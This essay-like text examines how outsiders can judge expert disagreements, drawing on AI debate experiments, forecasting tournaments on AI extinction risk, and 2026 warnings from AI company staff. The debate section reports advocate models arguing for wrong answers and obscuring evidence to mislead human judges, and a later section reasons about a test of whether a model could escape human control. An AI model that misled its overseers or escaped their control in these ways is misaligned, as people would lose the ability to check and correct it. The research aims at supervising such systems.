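The best reply to Levy, which he mentions in a footnote, is that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch. For example, someone who could not find the two prime factors of 8,633 in an hour can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. An outsider can also build on whatever the rival experts agree about, and learn from them which issues the dispute depends on.

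Some of this work needs no special knowledge. Ballantyne notes that Socrates could show that respected Athenians contradicted themselves without relying on knowledge of their crafts. Watson gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the UK's vaccine committee declined to recommend vaccination for children aged 12 to 15 and the government authorised it a few days later. The committee had considered medical risks and benefits, while the government had also considered harms such as missed schooling. A careful reader who knew no immunology could notice that they were answering different questions.

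Experts need to agree about what would settle their dispute before a non-expert can use that agreement to judge it. The two sides of the debate over Singer's argument about famine relief disagree about whether ordinary intuitions about luxuries are evidence, so a non-expert who asks them which considerations matter most will get conflicting answers. When experts do agree on a decisive test, they will probably settle the dispute themselves once someone carries it out.

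Watson suggests getting help from experts in neighbouring fields. A patient who cannot judge between two surgeons might ask a family doctor she trusts. As Levy would point out, this again extends trust she already has. It may still help, because neighbouring experts know much more than she does and may have less at stake. But if she knows no such expert, Watson says she may have to suspend judgement. He gives the same advice when the specialists remain divided, even if the experts on one side are more humble, honest and open than their opponents.

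### Tests of lay judgement

Philosophers have argued about these criteria far more than anyone has tested them. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) say there is no systematic empirical account of how novices choose experts, so they turn to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people evaluate messages in general. People compare a message with what they already believe and assess the arguments for it. They also consider whether the speaker had access to the relevant information, has been right before, has majority support and has a reason to be careful.

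This is close to Goldman's list, so his criteria seem to describe what people already do. But this does not show how often people who use the criteria choose the better expert.

More direct evidence comes from AI safety, where researchers want to know how people can supervise AI systems with more expertise than they have. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions that are difficult without specialist knowledge. The participants could consult GPT-4, a language model that was right about 75% of the time, and knew it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers.

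Reading both arguments made people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. This could happen because an outsider who learns to doubt a mostly reliable adviser will also doubt some of the adviser's correct answers. For example, if the arguments raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, and lowered it by 5 points on the rest, the two effects would cancel out.

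In another study by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked the model's answers by researching them online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had done better than either alone. They found that much of this success probably came from people already knowing some of the answers. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

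### Judging a debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides which answer is right. They hoped a judge could recognise the truth in a debate even if the judge could not have found it alone. The judge is in much the same position as Goldman's novice.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two language models read a short story and defended different answers to a question about it before a judge who could not see the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

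Hearing both sides seems important. Khan and colleagues also tested judges who heard only one advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. As Recchia and colleagues report, judges agreed more often with a more capable advocate, so their accuracy fell. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that two other teams also found judges less accurate when they heard one such advocate than when they heard a debate. In one of those experiments, many human judges answered incorrectly because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence.

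Results without a hidden text are less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates that gave judges only limited access to the text did not make them more accurate. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that when weaker language models were the judges, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone unless the debaters had information the judges lacked. In 2026 Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

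Carro and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with a total of 507 human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns, without any hidden text to quote from. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

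| What the judges read or did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A conversation with a single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate made individual judges significantly more accurate, but a single advocate did not. The judges began below the 50% that guessing would give, though, so much of the gain only brought them up to chance, and they were still wrong more than 40% of the time after debate. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related points, but the change they measured there was not statistically significant. An outsider choosing a theory would need the benefit to carry over, because she would rely on the theory to answer questions the debaters never discussed.

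Language models benefited less consistently from debate when they were the judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

### Why a hidden story is not like a disputed theory

The 88% accuracy in the short-story experiment is probably weak evidence about how well non-experts can judge persistent disputes. Both debaters in that experiment had the story, which settled the question, but the judge did not. A debater who was right could usually quote a passage that supported him, and Khan and colleagues had a program check the quotations against the story. The judge then only had to understand a few sentences of ordinary English. Quoting the evidence would not settle a persistent dispute, because the experts disagree about what their shared evidence supports.

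Carro and colleagues' questions come closer, because the judges had to weigh competing claims about science and technology without a text to settle them. But these questions also have known answers, so one debater had to defend a statement that the available evidence contradicts. A debater defending a false theory of consciousness may have much better arguments, because able philosophers have spent careers answering objections to it. Seipel's account of the famine debate also suggests that an outsider may side with whichever debater shares her starting assumptions.

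Researchers cannot run the same test on free will or consciousness, because they do not know the right answers. They could approximate it with a dispute that experts have since settled, such as whether continents move. Judges who did not know the outcome would hear only the arguments and evidence available during the dispute. If they chose the theory that experts later accepted more often than they would by guessing, outsiders would have some reason to trust their own judgement of an open dispute.

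## Judging experts by their past predictions

Once a dispute ends, an outsider can look up which experts were right. Goldman thinks such track records may be the outsider's best evidence about whom to trust, better than the experts' arguments, credentials and interests. But to judge an expert's past answers, the outsider would have to know the right ones, and she has no expertise in the field.

Goldman's solution is that a claim may require expertise to judge at one time and none at another. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see for themselves. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, an outsider can infer that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns how he makes them. She can judge a mechanic the same way, by whether her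 air conditioner works after the repair he recommended.

Goldman adds that luck rarely produces the right answer to a question with many possible answers. If ten out of 10,000 medicines would cure a patient, a doctor who chose at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of picking one of them. That is about as unlikely as correctly guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions in a row.

Goldman thinks an outsider who has found a few experts with good records may also trust the people those experts have trained or whose expertise they recognise, even if she has never checked those people's predictions. He admits she will often have no records to start from. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right.

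### What a record has to contain

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. This made him wonder what the word "expert" meant, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for future events and the organisers score the forecasts. Generalists with the best records became known as superforecasters.

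Tournaments need claims clear enough to score, such as a 70% chance of a war before a certain date. An analyst who warns only of "growing tension" can say he was right whatever happens. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty for the 70% forecast is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if there is a war and 0.7² = 0.49 if there is none.

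A record also has to be long. Suppose one expert gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 60%. After ten questions the worse expert will be ahead 24% of the time, and after a hundred about 6% of the time. Luck matters even more if an outsider picks the best record from a crowd, because if a thousand people guess the answers to ten questions, one will probably get them all right.

An outsider can judge experts by their past predictions only if the outcomes arrive before she has to decide and resemble the question she cares about. Economic forecasters are fairly accurate about the near future but overconfident about a year or two ahead, according to New York Fed research that Axios reported in *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). An outsider who judged them by their near-term record would trust their longer-term forecasts too much.

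AI systems can build up long records quickly, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But a long record on one kind of question does not guarantee success on another. About a year before that report, researchers tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won, and the systems did significantly worse.

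### Why philosophical theories leave no record

Most philosophical theories do not predict anything that an outsider could check later. A physicalist and someone who believes in an immaterial mind both expect an anaesthetic to make a patient unconscious. When it does, the outsider learns nothing about which of them to believe, because the outcome was equally probable on both theories. Consequentialists and deontologists can agree about everything that will happen after a lie and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

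Some philosophical theories do make testable predictions. If a philosopher's theory of mind implies that no machine could ever write a good poem, a good poem by a machine would count against it. Philosophers also make predictions about philosophy itself. Hobbes, Hume and Kant, for example, promised that their work would bring agreement, and it didn't. Their mistakes are evidence about how well philosophers predict what other philosophers will think, but they do not show whether Kant was right about duty.

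Goldman's suggestion that proven experts can vouch for others does not help either. An outsider would first have to find a philosopher who had proved reliable about consciousness or duty, but nobody has a checkable record on those questions.

### When everyone follows the best record

Track records can mislead people even when everyone can see them, as Huang shows in *Track Records* with a computer model of a scientific community. The scientists try to discover a coin's probability of landing heads, which is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her credences, though some make larger errors than others. She then combines her credences with those of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far. Some scientists listen only to the top 5% and others to the top half, and they differ in how much weight they give to their colleagues.

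Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked their colleagues but relied only on their own tosses. Over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the top predictors had less accurate beliefs on average. Being widely consulted was also a much weaker sign of accuracy in their community.

Both problems start with luck. In the early rounds, some scientists have good records only because the coin landed the way they predicted. Their colleagues adopt their opinions, and the community soon thinks alike. Longer records do little to correct the mistake, because people with similar beliefs get similar scores. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who predicts 72% has an expected Brier penalty only 0.0004 per toss higher than one who predicts 70%. The better scientist would need about 5,700 tosses to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

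Huang found that scientists became much more accurate if they waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone. Having half of them choose their advisers at random also helped, but less. In a related model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, scientists slowly learn whom to trust, and the most reliable ones end up advising the rest.

An outsider can still learn a lot from a long record. In Huang's community of scientists who relied only on their own tosses, the ranking became a good guide to accuracy. But the model gives her reason to be wary of following whoever the experts admire, because that person's reputation may come from a few lucky results. It also weakens Goldman's suggestion that experts with good records can vouch for others, unless those records are long.

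### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts about AI can be tested, at least in part. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and everyone could revise their forecasts again after further debate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. For outcomes too distant to score, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

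The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters on extinction from any cause. Few participants changed their minds, although they were paid to persuade one another.

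People who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. Superforecasters were better at this than experts, but their advantage came from predicting what other superforecasters thought. They may have known their own community well, so their advantage may not be a reason to trust their risk estimates over the experts'.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. An outsider should therefore not assume that the experts' median is what AI researchers in general believe.

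### What the participants got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Three of the questions were about AI systems' scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

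| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts, but less than they seem to. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That calculation treats the outcomes as independent, though all four depended on how quickly AI models improved. If one unexpectedly fast improvement explains them all, the four outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence, which would favour the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1.

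An earlier contest had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores, and a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

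The experts had no such advantage on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule assuming that nothing would change, or one assuming that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant, but not clearly more accurate than assuming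 that trends would continue.

### What short-run accuracy says about extinction

The institute found that the forecasters who were most accurate on the 38 questions did not favour either side of the disagreement about extinction, so an outsider could not settle the disagreement by siding with them. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

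The study compared people's accuracy on short-run questions with their opinions on long-run ones. Nobody can yet measure long-run accuracy, so the result does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting. It also does not show that the two sides are equally likely to be right.

It could also have missed a modest relationship. Suppose the correlation between people's real forecasting skill and their estimates of AI risk is 0.2, but only 40% of the variation in their scores on the 38 questions comes from skill and the rest from luck. The correlation between their scores and their risk estimates would then be about 0.2 × √0.4, or 0.13, which is below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 people.

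Near-term results also cannot distinguish well between people who disagree about extinction but make similar predictions about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast.

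Faster AI progress than expected gives the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. But they disagree with the experts about how dangerous advanced AI would be. In a survey after the tournament, participants considered a future in which cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%.

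Waiting until 2100 will do little to show which group forecast better. If humanity survives, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI over the experts' 3%, but only by a ratio of 1.03 to 1, because the two groups gave survival probabilities of 99.62% and 97%. If AI does cause extinction, almost nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback comes slowly and short-run events that indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find.

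Some of the tournament's questions about 2030 may be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

### LEAP and the Millennium Prize problems

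In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, together with 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. About 1,400 members of the public also take the survey.

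Asking the same people repeatedly shows how their views change. In spring 2026, panellists again rated how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

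Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, so an upward revision does not prove that the first forecast was unreasonable. But if their revisions keep going in the same direction, they are probably reacting too slowly. The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that one of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours.

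LEAP had also asked in 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

It took about a year. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the company's AI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September 2026, 88 hours after it had started them. *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026) explains that they showed the equations for fluid flow can break down. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* (Scientific American), which appeared before the proof, reports that Anthropic's model Claude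 had quickly given up on an earlier attempt, when the problem had been open for nearly 170 years.

These proofs do not show that 60% was the wrong probability, because a 60% forecast allows for either outcome. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. To check a forecaster's calibration, an outsider would need many claims that he rated 60% likely.

One event can still favour some forecasters over others, especially if it comes early. The table below shows the Brier penalty for three forecasts. It also shows the chance of a solution within a year that each forecast implies, assuming the forecaster gave a solution the same chance in every year that the problems remained open.

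| Chance of a solution by 2040 | Brier penalty | Implied chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 2.3% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 5.9% |
| 81% | 0.04 | 10.5% |

The solution alone favours someone who said 81% over someone who said 30% by 2.7 to 1. If both had spread their probabilities evenly in this way, its early arrival would raise the ratio to about 4.5 to 1. But a forecast that gave an event a 5.9% chance is not refuted when the event happens, since about one in seventeen such events should happen. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds little as a second test, because both proofs followed the same rapid improvement in AI models.

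Forecasts that seem to differ from LEAP's may be answers to a different question. In late 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 38% chance in answer to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). They were forecasting who or what would solve the next problem, while LEAP's experts could count substantial help from AI with any of them. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Metaculus forecasters expected slower progress.

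### A survey figure that meant something else

Even the people running a survey can misread its results. The LEAP survey asked its expert panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" AI progress in 2030, over two slower scenarios, as the best description of the world. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute's first LEAP report misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, as titotal explained on the Effective Altruism Forum.

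The two figures can differ widely. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress were slower. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should expect a share of

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

If she instead expects a share of 23%, her probability of rapid progress is only about 4%. Nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from the survey without knowing what they thought of the panel. Some may also have answered the wrong question, and one superforecaster admitted he had.

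The institute corrected the report after titotal and another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem. It defended asking about the panel's future votes, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the votes and score the forecasts. It also said the mistake did not affect the report's main findings. titotal suggested asking panellists directly for their probability of rapid progress and adding a separate question that could be scored.

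The format of an answer can matter as much as the wording of a question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction, the median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Forecasters and AI experts may be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested them when the institute published the result. An outsider should therefore be cautious with very small figures. One example is the 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 that LEAP's experts gave in a survey cited by the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

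## AI safety experts who have seen different evidence

Brennan's argument requires the experts to be peers, and by Kelly's definition peers are equally familiar with the relevant evidence. Philosophers of mind come close to this, because they can all read the same books and papers. AI safety researchers are much further from it, because some work every day with models that their employers have not released, while others know only what the companies publish.

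Unequal evidence can help an outsider by giving her a reason to trust some experts more than others. But it also means that the share of experts on each side no longer measures the chance that the side is right. Suppose that 1,000 experts all think some danger is 10% likely. Fifty of them, or 5%, then see a company's confidential result that makes the danger 33% likely, and they start to warn the public. If the company shows the same result to another 900, who also start warning, the share rises to 95%, but the danger is still only 33% likely.

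### Who can see what

In late 2026, access to evidence about the most advanced AI systems is roughly as follows:

| Group | What its members can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI companies | their own company's unreleased models, tests and internal discussions | other companies' internal results |
| Outside evaluators | whatever a company invites them to examine | everything else in the company |
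| Governments | confidential reports from companies and allied agencies | most day-to-day research |
| Academics | released models and published research | unreleased models |
| The public | released models, company reports and the news | unreleased models and confidential tests |

Academics and staff of AI companies each know things that the other group does not. A virologist at a university, for example, may be a much better judge than company staff of whether an AI system could help someone make a deadly virus. Access to evidence also varies within a company, since someone who trains new models may never see the results of a confidential safety test.

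### What an insider's belief is worth

Let H be the claim that a company's next model could escape human control, and suppose an outsider thinks H is 10% likely. The company runs a confidential test that gives an alarming result 90% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if H is false. The outsider never sees the result, but she learns that all the insiders who saw it believe H.

If they would believe H only after an alarming result, she can infer that the result was alarming. Such a result is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, times as probable if H is true. Her odds on H were 1 to 9, so they become

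1/9 × 4.5 = 1/2,

which is a probability of about 33%. It makes no difference whether five insiders saw the result or five hundred, because they are all reacting to the same test. They may well be overconfident, since on her figures H is still more likely to be false than true. But she is using their belief only as a sign of what they saw.

Now suppose there was an 80% chance that the insiders would have believed H whatever the test showed. The probability that they believe H is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if H is true, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it is false. The first figure is only about 1.17 times the second, so she should raise her probability for H from 10% to about 11%.

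| Chance that insiders would have believed H anyway | Probability of H after learning that they believe it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the company published the result, she could move to 33% however inclined its staff were to believe H.

People provide much better evidence when they go against their inclinations. If insiders who lean towards H see the result and still reject H, the result must have been reassuring, and the outsider should lower the probability they give H to about 1.4%. If there was instead an 80% chance that the insiders would have rejected H whatever they saw, the outsider should lower it only to about 9%.

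An expert who rejects H without seeing the test tells her nothing about the result. So she needs to know what evidence each person has seen before she compares those who warn about AI with those who dismiss the warnings.

### The warnings of summer and autumn 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), of a "real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

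The letter's more than a thousand signatures don't show an outsider how many signers believe AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi points out that people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the risks. The letter also did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it too, so their employees risked little by signing.

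The warnings became much more explicit in September. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from other current and former employees. One was Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and said the view was common among her peers.

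These warnings resemble the insiders' belief in H, but neither Coxon nor Hubinger said he had seen a present model that could cause a catastrophe. According to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), Coxon said current models pose no significant risk and that he was extrapolating about a year ahead, or perhaps two or three. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, in a post that Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026) reproduces. He worried instead that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

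Insiders at AI companies can see better than outsiders how much of their company's research AI already does and how quickly each new model improves on the last. They know less about what would happen after AI began to improve itself rapidly, because nobody has seen that happen.

An outsider can accept that the insiders have the first kind of knowledge without accepting all their predictions. Suppose she thinks that rapid self-improvement is 40% likely in the next few years, that it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that no catastrophe would happen without it. She then gives catastrophe a 4% chance. If the insiders convince her that rapid self-improvement is 80% likely, this rises to 8%. To go much higher, she would also have to trust their opinion about what happens next. They have some private evidence about that, such as how well their methods control unreleased models,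 but those models are much weaker than the ones they fear.

### Whether people with the same access agree

Everyone who saw the result of the confidential test came to the same conclusion, but the staff of AI companies have come to different ones. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the AI debates described earlier and has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more.

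Others were less sure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, though he found the pace of development frightening. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

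Some people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted that AI would cause mass death, according to a summary by the Albanian news site Mesazhi. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he gave so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* reports that Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who has since co-founded the company Adaption, told an interviewer that extinction "isn't a credible risk".

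These doubters may not have seen Anthropic's unreleased models, so they shouldn't be counted as people who saw Hubinger's evidence and rejected his conclusion. Fraser worked for a different company, Hooker had left Google, and Coxon's former colleague had left OpenAI. Fraser's remark is also compatible with Hubinger's forecast, since an outcome can have a 10% chance without being inevitable.

Irving and Nanda are a better comparison, because both have worked on AI safety at leading companies. Even so, an extra test seen by only one of them is unlikely to explain the gap between an estimate of 50% and one near 10%. Their evidence would have to differ by a likelihood ratio of about 9 to 1, twice as strong as the alarming result in the example. They may instead be interpreting similar evidence differently, in which case an outsider who saw all of it would still have to decide whose interpretation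 to trust.

She also cannot learn from these interviews what most insiders think. Palisade found people through its own contacts, interviewed a disproportionate number of safety researchers, and had published 12 of its 22 recordings when Smartmania reported on them. Palisade says the sample is not representative. The BBC's handful of sceptics is not representative either.

### Money and hiring

Many commentators think AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful, or to persuade governments to burden smaller competitors with regulation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also points out that company leaders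 were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it weakens the warnings as evidence of what insiders have seen. If Amodei and others already held these views before they had any unreleased models, they are like the insiders who would probably have believed H anyway. The survey's median estimate of 10% was also close to the figures Nanda and Hubinger gave, so people may reach such figures without private evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years and only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for the survey replied.

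Coxon had less to gain than most. Anthropic employees receive their first shares after six months, and he resigned after four, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their value. The newsletter Big Technology argues that public alarm could lead politicians to block data centres and hurt both companies' plans to go public. It adds that people who speak out may gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

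People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". A column in Financial Express notes that Nvidia supplies much of the computing equipment AI companies use, and that Meta's strategy of supporting open models may influence Mark Zuckerberg's view that people overstate the risks. An outsider would expect Huang to say this whether or not AI was dangerous, so his statement should hardly lower her estimate of the risk. The same applies to reassurance from an employee whose savings are in his company's shares.

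Hiring may explain AI company employees' views on risk better than money does. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* traces the idea that AI could wipe out humanity to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the forum LessWrong, and says the idea has long circulated among researchers. Some people who already believe it take jobs at AI companies to make the technology safer. Nanda says he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risk. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, told the BBC that employees of AI companies had not just started worrying that AI would kill everyone.

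Coxon says that Anthropic's staff understand what is at stake but that many at OpenAI have not really taken it in. Anthropic's staff may have seen more worrying evidence, but a company known for its concern about safety would also attract more worried people. Likewise, people who think the danger absurd may be happier at a company whose leaders agree, and people who become frightened may resign from it.

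A change of mind is harder to explain by hiring. Clark was asking "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, wrote in a comment on the July letter that the recent pace of progress had been a shock. Something made them both revise their opinions, and they were well placed to notice it. But both were talking about speed, and neither gave a probability of extinction, so an outsider should take their remarks mainly as evidence that AI is advancing faster than its developers expected.

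### Secrets and silence

Employees often cannot describe the evidence behind their opinions. Some companies have also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disclose information or criticise the company. NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up shares worth nearly $1 million because he would not sign one.

Confidentiality makes demands for evidence, such as Hooker's, difficult to interpret. A company's staff might be unable to publish an alarming test result without permission, so outsiders should not conclude that no such result exists just because none has been published. Sceptics inside the company can't publish reassuring results without permission either.

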